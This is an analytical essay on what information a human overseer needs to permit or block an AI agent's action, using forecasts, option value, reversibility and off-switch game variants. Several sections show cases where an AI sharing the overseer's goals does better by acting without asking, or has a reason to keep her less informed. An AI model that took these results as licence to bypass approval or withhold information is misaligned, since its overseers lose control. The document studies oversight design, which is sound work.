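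A second operator with different values could rule differently on the same forecast. Suppose the stack consists of empty crates, and the item is a spare part that a customer needs today. She might then value a toppled stack at −50, a dropped item at −100 and a normal pick at +1000. With a failing bracket, her expected payoff is 0.7 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.1 × 1000 = +45, so she should permit the pick. The forecast lets both operators rule correctly, while a recommendation to block would mislead the second one.

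With the forecast, the overseer also doesn't need to understand the cause. Tong's operator has no background in robotics and doesn't need to know what a shelf bracket is. In Tong's software example, a coding agent proposes to rewrite a company's login module and finds that the change would expose a hidden timing fault. The chief executive who has to approve the change isn't a programmer, but can still judge how bad it would be if some users were intermittently unable to log in.

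### Why the outcome forecast is enough, and nothing shorter is

An outcome forecast is decision-sufficient for every overseer who values only the outcomes on a given list, maximizes expected payoff, and has no information of their own about which outcome will occur.

After reading the full account x, such an overseer has an expected payoff E[U] equal to the sum of p(o | x) × v(o). The account affects this sum only through the forecast, which is the set of probabilities p(o | x). Two accounts with the same forecast therefore give her the same expected payoff, and she should make the same ruling on both. If the result of blocking is also uncertain, the forecast must cover that result too, and v(o) is no longer measured from a fixed zero.

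No summary coarser than the forecast is enough for all of these overseers. Suppose a summary uses the same wording for two accounts with different forecasts, p and q.

1. Some outcome o must be more probable under p than under q.
2. Let c be the midpoint between p(o) and q(o).
3. Take an overseer who values o at 1 − c and every other outcome at −c.
4. Her expected payoff from permitting is p(o) − c under the first forecast, which is positive, and q(o) − c under the second, which is negative.

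Suppose two accounts of an AI's action lead to different forecasts but have the same summary, and an overseer should permit the action after one account and block it after the other. She can't tell from the summary which account she has, so if both can occur, her rulings will be worse on average than if she had the full account. A summary that serves every overseer of this kind must therefore let them recover the exact forecast.

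The second half of the proof requires a summary to serve people with very unusual values, but real overseers are more alike. It helps to know roughly how large their values are. Suppose every operator in the warehouse values a toppled stack at somewhere between −800 and −1200, and they agree on everything else. With a failing bracket, their expected payoffs range from −700 to −980, so "block" is the right recommendation for all of them. Knowing only that they all rank the outcomes in the same order doesn't help much, because that half of the proof still works if one replaces o with "an outcome at least this good".

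Small errors in a forecast also do little damage. Suppose the robot rounds its probabilities, which moves at most 1 percent of the total probability between outcomes. The first operator's values range from −1000 to +500, so the error changes her expected payoff by at most 0.01 × 1500 = 15. If the error leads her to the wrong ruling, the true expected payoff was within 15 of zero, so she loses at most 15. The rounded forecast is thus decision-sufficient to within 15 for her. The same rounding could be far too crude for an overseer who might lose a million.

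### A ladder of reports

The table lists five kinds of report, from a recommendation to a full account. Each can be worked out from the one below it, though some steps also require the overseer's values. The examples are for a pick from a failing bracket.

| Report | Example | Enough for | What the AI must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Block" | One ruling by one overseer, or by several who would agree | Outcome probabilities, her values, and any facts she has that could reverse the ruling |
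| Expected U | −840 | Also weighing the action against an alternative of known value | The same, with the sizes of her values |
| Outcome forecast | 70% topple, 20% drop, 10% normal | Any overseer who values only these outcomes | Outcome probabilities, but not her values |
| Full belief about the state | "The bracket is certainly failing" | Any decision that depends on the bracket's condition | Probabilities of the possible states |
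| Full account | Camera frames, force readings and reasoning | Also checking how the AI reached its belief | Only what it has observed and worked out |

As the reports get fuller, the AI needs less information about the overseer, but the overseer has to do more of the reasoning herself. She can follow a recommendation without thinking. To use a forecast, she has to weigh the outcomes, and to use a belief about the state, she has to know how failing brackets behave. Tong's operator would probably be no better off with the raw force readings than with no report, though an engineer might learn a great deal from them.

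Expected U is more useful than a recommendation when the overseer has an alternative the AI doesn't know about. Suppose the robot can't see the bracket either, so the expected payoff is +49 and the robot recommends permitting the pick. If the operator could instead send a worker with a ladder, for a payoff of 100, she should block the pick, which she can work out from the +49 but not from the recommendation alone.

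A forecast for one action may not help with another. If the operator wants to know whether to close the aisle or have the shelf repaired, the robot's belief about the bracket is more directly useful than the chance that a high-speed pick topples the stack, as long as she or someone she can ask knows what to do about a failing bracket.

The overseer can also combine a belief with her own evidence more easily. If the robot reports its probability that a bracket is failing and she then hears a creak, she can update that probability herself, as long as the robot hasn't already counted the creak. If it may have, she also needs to know what evidence its estimate is based on, though a list would usually be enough without the whole account. She may need much more if she doubts the robot's honesty or reasoning.

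### The code type in the File Deletion Game

The overseer in the File Deletion Game privately knows which version her computer runs, whereas the operator in the warehouse knows nothing about the shelf that the robot doesn't. If the overseer also learns the code type, her average payoff rises from 1 to 2. No report could do better, because she then permits exactly the actions with a positive U. The code type is therefore a decision-sufficient summary, no matter how long the code is or how much work the AI put into inspecting it.

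A recommendation can't achieve this if she always follows it. Even if the AI knows all the payoffs in the table, it doesn't know her version. For legacy code, it expects permitting to average +1, so it recommends permitting. For modern code, the average is 0, so it has no reason to prefer either ruling. If it recommends blocking modern code, an overseer who always obeys averages 0.5, half of what she would get by ignoring the AI and ruling on her version alone.

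The recommendation is long enough to avoid this failure, since the code type is also a choice between two words. If she knows that the AI answers "permit" for legacy code and "block" for modern code, she can work out the code type from its answer and average 2. But on version 2.0 she would have to do the opposite of what it recommends every time. Garber and colleagues also study a version of the game in which the players exchange messages before acting. The number of different messages each player can send matters there. The wording has no effect, because both players know what each message stands for. But a real user who sees the word "block" is unlikely to read it as the name of a code type.

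An ordinary outcome forecast has a similar weakness. For modern code, the AI forecasts a 50% chance of a crash and a 50% chance of a fast, successful deletion. Taken literally, this forecast has an average value of 0, even though the overseer could tell at once which outcome would happen on her machine. She needs a forecast for each case she can tell apart, such as "This will crash version 1.0, but on version 2.0 it will delete the files." To write it, the AI has to know that the version matters, but it doesn't need to know which version she has.

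A forecast of this kind could have to list 1,024 cases if the outcome depended on ten yes-or-no facts about her computer. Naming the code type might then be shorter, provided she knew what it implied for her machine. The AI could also ask her which version she has. With her answer, the code type and her payoffs, it could give the right recommendation in all four cells, and she would average 2 by following it.

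## Predicted consequences, uncertainty and reversibility

The usual short list of facts for an overseer covers what an action will probably do, how uncertain that is, and whether anyone can undo it. If she has no information of her own about the outcome, a forecast lets her decide as well as the full account would. But she often does have such information, and then even an honest and accurate forecast can be useless to her.

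### Conditional forecasts

In a variant of the File Deletion Game, an AI holds one of two deletion programs, A or B, with equal probability. Program A deletes the right files on version 1.0 of the operating system, for a payoff of +5, and crashes version 2.0, for a payoff of −5. Program B does the reverse. The overseer knows which version she has. The AI knows which program it holds but considers the two versions equally likely, so with either program it forecasts equal chances of success and a crash.

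This forecast would prove exactly right over many runs, but it never varies, so it can't change her ruling. She expects 0 from permitting and 0 from blocking, with or without it. If the AI names the program instead, she permits only in the half of cases where the program suits her system and averages 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the name is worth 2.5 more to her than the forecast.

Let x be the AI's full account and y what the overseer already knows. To decide well, she needs the probability of each outcome given both, p(o | x, y). An ordinary forecast gives p(o | x), which averages over everything she might know. The two are equal if y has no bearing on the outcome given x, as in the warehouse example. Otherwise, she can't work out p(o | x, y) from p(o | x) without knowing how y affects the outcome of this particular action, and the forecast doesn't include that information.

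As in the original game, the overseer needs a separate forecast for each case she can tell apart. An AI can look for the right conditions for these forecasts by working out why its own forecast is uncertain. If the 50 percent comes from a single fact the AI can't see, the AI should mention that fact in its report, because the overseer may know it or be able to look it up. The AI can leave out any condition that wouldn't change her ruling.

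In the accident where an agent's cleanup followed Windows junctions into a developer's live files, a useful warning would have been "This removes only test files, unless the folder contains links to other places." The developer could then have looked for links, but the agent could have given this warning only if it had considered that links might exist.

### Choosing which outcomes to list

Whoever writes a forecast must also decide which outcomes to distinguish. Merging two outcomes loses nothing if the overseer values them equally, and the reasoning is the same as for Marschak's rule for payoff-relevant descriptions. But merging outcomes she values differently can reverse her decision to permit or block the action.

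In Tong's warehouse, a pick from a sound bracket has a 5 percent chance of going normally but leaving the stack unstable later. The operator values this outcome at 0, so the robot could call it a normal pick without changing the operator's decision. Suppose a second operator has people working under that shelf and values later instability at −10,000. Her expected payoff is 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 + 0.05 × (−10,000) = −70, so she should block the pick. If the robot listed the outcome only as "normal pick", which she also values at 0, she would calculate +430 and permit it.

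The AI also can't drop outcomes just because they are improbable. Each outcome contributes its probability times its value, so a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a value of −1,000,000 lowers the expected payoff by 1,000, which more than outweighs +430. To know which rare outcomes to keep, the AI needs at least a rough idea of what this overseer would consider a disaster. Tong's robot doesn't know whether its operator puts safety above speed. The work therefore can't be split cleanly, with the AI supplying the probabilities and the overseer supplying the values, because writing the list takes some knowledge of both.

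Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes a similar limit on automated checks of software. Each check compares a program with a stated requirement, so it can't find a fault in a case the requirement omits. Only the people the software is for can decide what the requirement should have been. The overseer could likewise write the list herself ("Tell me the chance that anything leaves the company or that a customer loses data") and have the AI fill in the probabilities, so that the AI doesn't have to guess what she values. But her list will also have gaps if she doesn't know what the program can do.

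The AI and the overseer can't list an outcome that neither has thought of. The AI can add a line for "anything else" and give it a probability, but the overseer can't value that line unless she knows how bad it could be. Suppose the listed outcomes average +430 and there is a 1 percent chance of something unlisted. Since 0.99 × 430 = 425.70, permitting is worthwhile as long as the unlisted outcomes average no worse than −42,570.

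One can set such a limit by restricting what the action can reach, without predicting what it will do. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype of an agent that browses the web and runs code. The agent's browser and code run inside containers, sealed-off environments that limit its access to the user's own files. Users can also give it a list of permitted websites, and it then has to ask before visiting any other. An overseer who knows these restrictions can rule out some kinds of harm without imagining how they might happen.

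### When the degree of uncertainty matters

If a ruling is final and the overseer can't learn more before making it, only the expected value of U matters. An action with a certain gain of 10 and an action with an even chance of gaining 120 or losing 100 both average +10, so she should permit both. The AI's high uncertainty about the second gives her no further reason to block it, because the average already takes the probabilities into account.

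Uncertainty starts to matter when she can ask for more information. Suppose U follows a normal distribution with mean 1, and an inspection would reveal U at a loss of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 1, the information is worth about 0.08, so she should permit the action without inspecting. If the standard deviation is 10, the information is worth about 3.5, so she should inspect first. The inspection breaks even at a standard deviation of about 2.3. An overseer who knows only that the action is worth +1 on average can't tell which of these situations she is in.

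Uncertainty is a reason to delay an action only if inspection would remove it. Suppose two deletion jobs each have a 40 percent chance of causing harm. In the first, the harm depends on whether the folder holds live files, which the overseer could find out in seconds by listing its contents. In the second, it depends on whether the network fails halfway through, which nobody can find out beforehand. Only the first job is worth delaying, even though the forecasts are identical. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about public projects, where delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. The AI would therefore do better to report the open question and what it would take to answer it than to give a general confidence score.

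The rule that only the average counts also assumes that the payoffs already reflect the overseer's attitude to risk. Sums of money usually don't. For example, a purchasing agent might propose an order that is equally likely to gain $12,000 or lose $10,000, an average gain of $1,000. If a firm values money by its logarithm, a standard way to model risk aversion in which doubling one's money is exactly as good as halving it is bad, its decision depends on how much money it has. A firm with $20,000 would end up with $32,000 or $10,000, which is as good to it as having √(32,000 × 10,000), or about $17,900, for certain. That is less than it has now, so it should block the order. For a firm with $1 million, the order is as good as having about $1,000,940 for certain, so that firm should permit it.

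Each firm could work this out if the agent reported both amounts and their probabilities, but not if it reported only the average gain. Risk aversion is therefore a reason to give the overseer the forecast and let her do the averaging. Tong's robot couldn't do it for her because it doesn't know how risk-averse she is.

A risk-averse overseer who rules on many requests also needs to know whether the actions could fail together. Suppose each of 100 actions has a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than five actions fail is less than one in a thousand. If all 100 depend on one assumption that has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 1 percent chance of losing 100,000. The 100 separate forecasts are the same in both cases. Ghanem argues that failures of the second kind are likely when one family of AI models writes, defends and tests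 the same software, although nobody has yet measured this across all three jobs.

Sometimes the AI has no firm probabilities to report. Take an action that gains 10 if it goes well and loses 20 if it goes badly. If p is the chance that it goes badly, its expected payoff is

10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p,

which is positive when p is below one third. If the AI can say only that p lies between 10 and 30 percent, the overseer can permit the action without knowing more. If the range is 10 to 40 percent, her ruling depends on how she treats ignorance. Taking the middle of the range, 25 percent, she would expect +2.5 and permit. Judging by the worst case, she would expect −2 and block.

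In either case, if the range includes the break-even point, a better estimate might be worth getting. Otherwise, she can probably stop asking. The OECD chapter discusses climate policy in similar terms. Nobody knows the probabilities of the worst outcomes, but waiting may still be useful if it will reveal more about them.

### Option value

Suppose the chance of harm in this example is now 40 percent, so the action gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 with probability 0.4. Its expected payoff depends heavily on what the overseer can do besides make one final ruling.

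| What the overseer does | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Permits the action for good | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Permits it and, if it goes badly, undoes it at once for 2 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 | +5.2 |
| Pays 1 to find out how it will go, then rules | 0.6 × 10 − 1 | +5 |

The forecast of the immediate result is the same in every row. An overseer who had only that forecast would block the action and get 0, which is 5.2 less than she could have got if the action was reversible. Permitting the action and undoing it if it goes badly is slightly better than finding out first how it will go, because undoing reduces her total only in the bad cases, while finding out first reduces it every time. If undoing took more than 2.5 off her total, finding out first would be better.

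The option value of a choice is the gain from keeping it open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher introduced this idea to environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry did so independently the same year. They considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if preserved. Fisher restates the model with two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). The owner can develop the land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent, and the owner learns the land's value if preserved before making the second decision.

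Permitting the action corresponds to developing the land, and blocking it for now corresponds to preserving the land. Let b be the overseer's gain from having the action take effect today, and let W be her uncertain payoff from having it in effect from tomorrow onwards. Never taking the action is worth 0.

1. If she permits it today, she expects b + E[W].
2. If she holds off and learns nothing, she will permit it tomorrow if E[W] is positive, so she expects max(0, E[W]).
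3. If she holds off and learns W, she will permit it only if W is positive, so she expects E[max(0, W)].

The option value is the third amount minus the second:

E[max(0, W)] − max(0, E[W]).

This is the formula for the value of perfect information about W, so it is never negative. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Before 1974, cost-benefit analysts commonly used the average future benefit, as if nobody would learn anything in the meantime, and Fisher admits he did too.

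Suppose the action now has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing 20. In both cases, having the action in effect today contributes 1 to the payoff, so b = 1 and W is 9 or −21.

| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Permit today | 7 |
| Hold off for a day and learn nothing | 6 |
| Hold off for a day and learn the answer | 8.1 |

If an overseer assumes she must rule now or not at all, she permits the action because its expected payoff is 7. If she will know the answer tomorrow, she should wait, because the option value is 8.1 − 6 = 2.1 and she loses only 1 by delaying a day. Bernanke (1980) gives this rule for businesses in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. A business should commit to an irreversible project only when delay costs more than the expected value of the information that would arrive.

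Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the value of acting now has to exceed the option value plus the value of being able to act later without having learned anything. Here that sum is 2.1 + 6 = 8.1, and acting today is worth 7, so she should wait. Comparing the 7 with the option value of 2.1 alone would wrongly favor acting, because by waiting she gives up only one day's benefit, not the whole 7.

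Traeger also settles a disagreement over terms. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the option value in environmental economics differs from the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for business investments, though Fisher had argued that they were the same. In the example, the environmental measure is 2.1, the value of learning to someone who has already decided to hold off. The investment measure is 8.1 − 7 = 1.1, the net gain from being able to hold off at all. The difference between them is the loss from delaying, so an AI that reports an "option value" without saying which one it means could mislead the overseer into counting that loss twice or not at all.

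The prospect of learning counts against acting today only because the action is permanent. In the earlier case where she can undo the action at a loss of 2, learning how it went counts in favor of permitting it. Permitting is worth −2 if she never finds out, because she would never know to undo it, and +5.2 if she finds out at once.

Blocking can also be irreversible. The post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often gradually reduces an action's benefits and sometimes misses a key window of opportunity. A security patch, for instance, is of little use after the attack it was meant to stop. In climate policy, according to the OECD chapter, waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. An overseer therefore needs to know how reversible both permitting and blocking are, because the fact that an action can't be undone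 is a weak reason to block it if blocking can't be undone either.

An overseer can also permit part of an action. In the example with a 40 percent chance of harm, suppose the overseer permits the action on 1 percent of the files, checks the result, and then decides on the rest. The trial loses 0.02 on average, and the remaining 99 percent is worth 0.6 × 9.9 = 5.94, for a total of 5.92. This is better than every option in the first table above. It works only if the trial shows what the full action would do and a small trial can do only a little harm, which isn't true of sending a password to a stranger.

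With choices of degree like this one, the prospect of learning no longer necessarily favours doing less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours doing less in more cases than economists had recognized, but not for people who are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

The OECD chapter found few estimates of how much option value matters in practice. A study of forests in Costa Rica concluded that uncertainty about their value justified preserving more of them, but that this mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a larger effect. They valued a further year to learn about the benefits at more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvements. The Costa Rican result suggests that an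 overseer should not judge an action by its reversibility when she has only a vague idea of what it would gain or harm.

### Actions that are only partly reversible

Real actions are rarely as clearly reversible or irreversible as the ones in these examples. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. The OECD chapter gives the example of a cleared forest that grows back and may look just like the old one but has different ecological features. "Reversible" in a report could therefore mean many things, and the overseer's ruling may depend on which meaning is intended.

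An overseer is deciding whether to permit an action that gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 with probability 0.4. Undoing a bad result loses another 2 and restores only part of the 20. If it restores three quarters, the net loss is 2 + 5 = 7, and permitting the action has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 7 = +3.2. If it restores half, the expected value is +1.2. If it restores less than 35 percent, the expected value is negative and the overseer should block the action.

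Someone also has to notice the harm while there is still time to undo it. Let q be the probability of this, and suppose that undoing the action restores everything. Permitting is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × [2q + 20(1 − q)] = −2 + 7.2q.

This is positive if q, the chance of noticing, is more than about 28 percent, which makes permitting the action better than doing nothing. But the overseer could instead check first, which is worth +5 after subtracting 1 for the check. Permitting the action without checking is better than that only if q is more than about 97 percent.

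A backup can't restore a deleted file if nobody notices the loss until the backup has expired. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) list failure detection and safe recovery as separate conditions for giving an agent more scope, along with clear limits on its authority and suitable human control. They also find that researchers have documented agents' abilities more thoroughly than whether anyone can detect and repair their failures. Many evaluations take place in environments that the researchers can reset, so they provide little evidence about recovery in a live system.

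### Forecasts that cover later choices

Reversibility and uncertainty drop out as separate items if the forecast runs far enough ahead. Let a plan consist of a ruling and everything the overseer would do afterwards, depending on what she learns. She can then choose between plans by the same formula as before:

expected payoff of a plan = sum over final outcomes o of p(o | x, plan) × v(o).

The forecast for the plan "permit, and restore from the backup if anything goes wrong" is a 60 percent chance that the program deletes the right files and a 40 percent chance that it deletes live ones and the overseer restores them within the hour. If she values these outcomes at +10 and −2, the plan's expected value is +5.2, which she can calculate without being told that the action is reversible. The plan "list the folder first, then decide" has its own forecast, with an expected value of +5. That figure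 already includes the value of the inspection, so she doesn't need a separate measure of uncertainty either.

In this sense, predicted consequences are enough, but such a forecast is hard to write because it has to predict the overseer's own behaviour. The AI may know that a backup exists without knowing whether she would notice a missing file or bother to restore it. She probably knows this better than the AI does, so she needs a conditional forecast, such as "If you notice by Friday, you can restore everything." A good statement about reversibility contains this kind of forecast, and it briefly tells her how the outcome depends on what she does.

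A statement about reversibility also covers some outcomes that nobody has listed, while a forecast covers only the possibilities its writer considered. For example, a backup can restore a lost file whether the cause was a junction, a typing error or a fault no one has seen before. It doesn't help if the agent has emailed the file to the wrong person.

### Approval criteria in current systems

Many designers of AI agents use reversibility to decide when to involve an overseer. In Magentic-UI, developers give each type of action one of three labels, as part of a system that Mozannar and colleagues call an action guard. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the agent has to ask the user, while scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the agent goes ahead. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model judges whether that particular click needs approval.

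The labels are easy to apply and don't require a forecast. But reversibility affects only how much harm remains if the action goes wrong, not how likely that is. Suppose an upload has one chance in 1,000 of causing a harm of 20. Asking the user prevents an average harm of at most 0.02, so if answering takes effort equivalent to a harm of 1, the agent should go ahead even though the upload is irreversible. Conversely, an agent that treats deletion as reversible because a backup exists would never ask before deleting a file, even if nobody would notice the loss and restore it.

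A rule for when an agent must ask for approval also doesn't ensure that the overseer has the information she needs to answer. A rule about irreversible actions would have made the agent that wanted to send raw invoice rows to an auditor stop for approval. But the overseer would still not have known what the file contained, even if she knew that it couldn't be recalled once sent.

Ghanem proposes a longer list of criteria for security work and calls reversibility the most important one, because it "converts an error into a cost". The framework is conceptual and not backed by an experiment, but its criteria correspond quite closely to quantities in the calculations above.

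| Ghanem's criterion | Closest quantity in the calculation |
|---|---|
| Consequence | Size of the harm if the action is wrong |
| Reversibility | Cost of undoing the action, and the harm that would remain |
| Time-criticality | Cost of delaying the ruling |
| Verifiability | Chance that an independent check would catch a bad action |
| Adversarial exposure | Chance that an attacker has distorted the information behind the forecast |

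Under these criteria, an agent may sort security alerts entirely on its own. It may cut off a suspicious connection if the block expires automatically and a person later checks a sample of such decisions. It may disconnect a live server without approval only if there is a tested way to restore it automatically. If a competent person wouldn't have enough time to review an action, asking for approval isn't a real option, so the remaining choices are to let the agent act within fixed limits or not to automate the task.

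The list doesn't include what the action would gain or, as a separate criterion, the probability that the action is wrong, although the last two criteria bear on that probability. Both affect whether the overseer should permit the action. In the examples above, lowering the chance of harm from 40 to 10 percent raised the expected value of a permanent action from −2 to +7. Leaving them out makes more sense if the criteria are for deciding in advance how much autonomy to allow for a whole class of actions, since probabilities and gains vary from one request to the next.

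Singapore's official Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI asks organizations to require human approval for irreversible actions, and also for high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and anything beyond limits the user has set. The last test lets the overseer use her own values to choose some of what she hears about, so the designer doesn't have to guess all of those values.

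Under European law, the rules that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the kind of external action it takes, and whose rights that action affects, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). An agent that screens job applications is high-risk under the EU's AI Act. A customer-service agent may become high-risk if a company uses it in decisions about credit or insurance. An employer could invite a wrongly rejected applicant back the next day, so a test based on reversibility alone might allow the agent to send the rejection without asking first. An overseer who has to comply with the Act would also need to know that the message decides someone's job application.

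## How the overseer's information affects whether the AI waits for permission

An overseer can use a good report only if the AI stops and asks for a decision. In the original off-switch game, an AI that shares the overseer's goals always does best to wait, because the overseer knows the action's utility, U. If the AI and the overseer each know something the other doesn't, waiting can be the worse choice even when they share the same goals.

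This already happens in the File Deletion Game, where the AI knows the code type, the overseer knows her version, and they can't exchange messages. If the AI always asks, the average payoff is 1. Garber and colleagues show that the best plan is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The overseer blocks modern code on version 1.0 and permits it on version 2.0, so the average is

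(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

No other pair of strategies does as well. The overseer would make the right decisions about modern code but the wrong ones about legacy code, blocking it on version 1.0 and permitting it on version 2.0. Asking about legacy code would yield −0.5 on average, while running it without asking yields +1.

A report of the code type is worth 1 if the AI always asks, and therefore only 1/4 if the AI may act alone. Letting the AI act alone partly substitutes for telling the overseer what the AI knows. The drawback is that the AI runs legacy code on version 2.0, which the overseer would have blocked if she had known.

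### Asking as a message

Under the best plan, the AI asks only about modern code, so an overseer who knows the plan can infer the code type from the request. The inference doesn't change her ruling here, but it does in another of Garber and colleagues' examples. In that example, the state consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. The overseer sees the first and the AI sees the second. The action is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they are the same.

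If the AI always asks, the overseer learns nothing about its number from a request. She expects +0.5 whichever number she sees, so she permits everything and averages 0.5. It is better for the AI to act when its number is 1 and ask only when it is 2. The overseer can then infer from a request that the AI's number is 2, so she permits the action if her own number is 1 and blocks it if hers is 2. This raises the average to 0.75.

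The overseer and the AI would do even better if the overseer saw only whether the numbers differ and the AI saw nothing. The AI would always ask, the overseer would always rule correctly, and the average would be 1. Together they would know less than before, since neither would know the numbers, but the overseer would have a decision-sufficient summary.

### When one side knows everything the other knows

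Garber and colleagues call a player's observations redundant if they give no evidence about the state beyond what the other player's observations give. They prove that if the AI's observations are redundant, there is a best plan in which it always waits for permission, and if the overseer's are redundant, there is one in which it never waits. Both results hold even if the better-informed player doesn't know the whole state, because nothing the other player has seen could improve the decision.

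The overseer and the AI can learn from messages what they did not observe themselves. If the AI can tell the overseer everything it has observed, she knows all that it knows, and always waiting for her permission is optimal. If she can tell the AI everything she has observed, never waiting is optimal. In the File Deletion Game, either message is enough to reach the full average payoff of 2, but only the AI's message leaves the decision with the overseer.

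Suppose the AI can already work out how the overseer would rule if she knew everything both of them know. Its recommendation is then decision-sufficient, but the AI could get the same payoff without asking, by acting when it would have recommended "permit" and shutting down when it would have recommended "block". If the AI asks anyway before taking the actions it favours, the overseer would be right to approve every time. A very high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless one also knows how well the AI screens its own proposals.

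Oversight improves the outcome only if the overseer knows something the AI doesn't, such as her own values, or if the AI may be wrong. Garber and colleagues' model leaves out AI error, because both players reason correctly and know the rules of the game. It also leaves out AIs whose aims differ from the overseer's. Error and differing aims are among the main reasons for having an overseer, so the result about never waiting applies only to an AI that she could already trust completely.

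### Better information can lead to less waiting

The AI does not always ask more often when the overseer is better informed. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant of the File Deletion Game that has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, A and B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| The overseer's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
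| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the overseer sees only the first digit of her version number, so she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. The average payoff of the action across those two versions is negative, so she blocks it on both and permits it on 2.0. The AI does best by asking about both types of code, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

The overseer then learns the full version number. She still blocks on 1.0, but permits on 1.1 because code B gains more there than code A loses. This policy works well for code B but poorly for code A, which she blocks on 1.0, where it would gain 1, and permits on 1.1, where it loses 2. Asking about code A yields an average of 1/3 and running it without asking yields 2/3, so the AI stops asking about it. The average payoff over both types of code rises to 4/3. It would have risen only to 7/6 if the AI had kept asking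 about both.

Giving the AI more messages can have the same effect. In Garber and colleagues' example, the AI can tell apart the three types of code, and the overseer can tell apart the four systems. The table shows a version in which the twelve combinations are equally likely and one payoff is raised slightly to break a tie in the original.

| The overseer's system | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
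| First | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Second | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| Third | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| Fourth | +20 | +20 | +20 |

If the AI can send only a bare request, it should always ask. The overseer then permits the action only on the fourth system, and the average is 5. If the AI can choose between two messages, it should use one for code 1 and the other for code 2, and run code 3 without asking, for an average of 6.58. If it asked about all three, two codes would have to share a message, and the average would be at most 6.50. The AI therefore uses the two messages for the types of code where a wrong ruling does the most harm. With three messages, it should always ask again, for an average of 6.92. Code 3 can be made arbitrarily common without changing this pattern, so adding a second message can make an AI that always asked almost never ask.

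None of this contradicts the theorem that extra information never lowers the payoff of the best plan. The payoff depends only on the states in which the action goes ahead, and asking is one way of selecting them. New information lets the players select sets of states that they couldn't select before, and the best of these may require the AI to ask more or less often. In the three-version example, with the full version number, the players can run the code in every state except the one worth −5, but only if the AI runs code A without asking.

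How often the AI asks for permission is also a poor measure of the overseer's control. In another example, when the overseer can't send messages, the AI asks in 20 percent of cases and shuts down in the rest. When she can send it a single yes-or-no message, it asks in 40 percent of cases, but it also acts without asking in another 20 percent, which it never did before. Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common outside constructed examples.

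### An overseer who ignores the meaning of a request

The theorem about payoffs assumes that the overseer draws the right conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues also study an overseer who draws no conclusion and rules as if she had come across the proposal by chance. They cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two ahead about each other. The best joint plan can also be hard to find, since deciding whether any plan reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, but the simpler overseer's rulings and the AI's best response to them are quick to calculate.

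More information can harm the overseer. In this example, she has some information about the row, the AI sees the column, and all six cells are equally likely.

| Row | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose the overseer can tell only whether the state is in row 3. She blocks in row 3 and permits otherwise, since rows 1 and 2 average +0.25. The AI asks in column A and shuts down in column B, for an average of 1/2. If she can see the exact row, she also blocks in row 2, because its two cells average −0.5. The AI's best response is then to ask every time, and the average falls to 1/3. An overseer who realized that the AI could ask only in column A would have permitted the action in row 2 and kept the average at 1/2. If the overseer doesn't take this into account, even an AI that shares her goals has a reason to keep her less informed.

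Tong calculates how much ignoring the request lowers the payoff in the warehouse. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and checking and blocking carry none. The robot knows that the bracket is failing but not what kind of operator it has. With probability b = 0.5, a pick with a failing bracket is worth −840 to the operator. Otherwise, she would want the pick even with a failing bracket. Her prior probability that the bracket is failing is q = 0.3.

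If the robot and operator can coordinate, they can agree that the robot asks only when the bracket is failing. Asking then gains b × 840 − 100, which is positive if b is above about 0.12. The operator's prior q doesn't affect this threshold, because the operator learns from the request that the bracket is failing. With b at 0.5, the agreement is worth 0.3 × (420 − 100) = 96 per pick on average.

If the operator ignores what the request implies, she decides on her prior alone. As before, she blocks only if q is above about 0.34, so at 0.3 she would approve. Asking would lose the robot 100 and change nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the pick probably brings down the stack. This failure occurs whenever b is above 0.12 and q is at or below 0.34. Tong describes the second threshold as what is lost when communication isn't credible, and suggests designing interfaces so that requests are rare enough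 to be informative. Prompting before every routine command makes requests common and therefore less informative.

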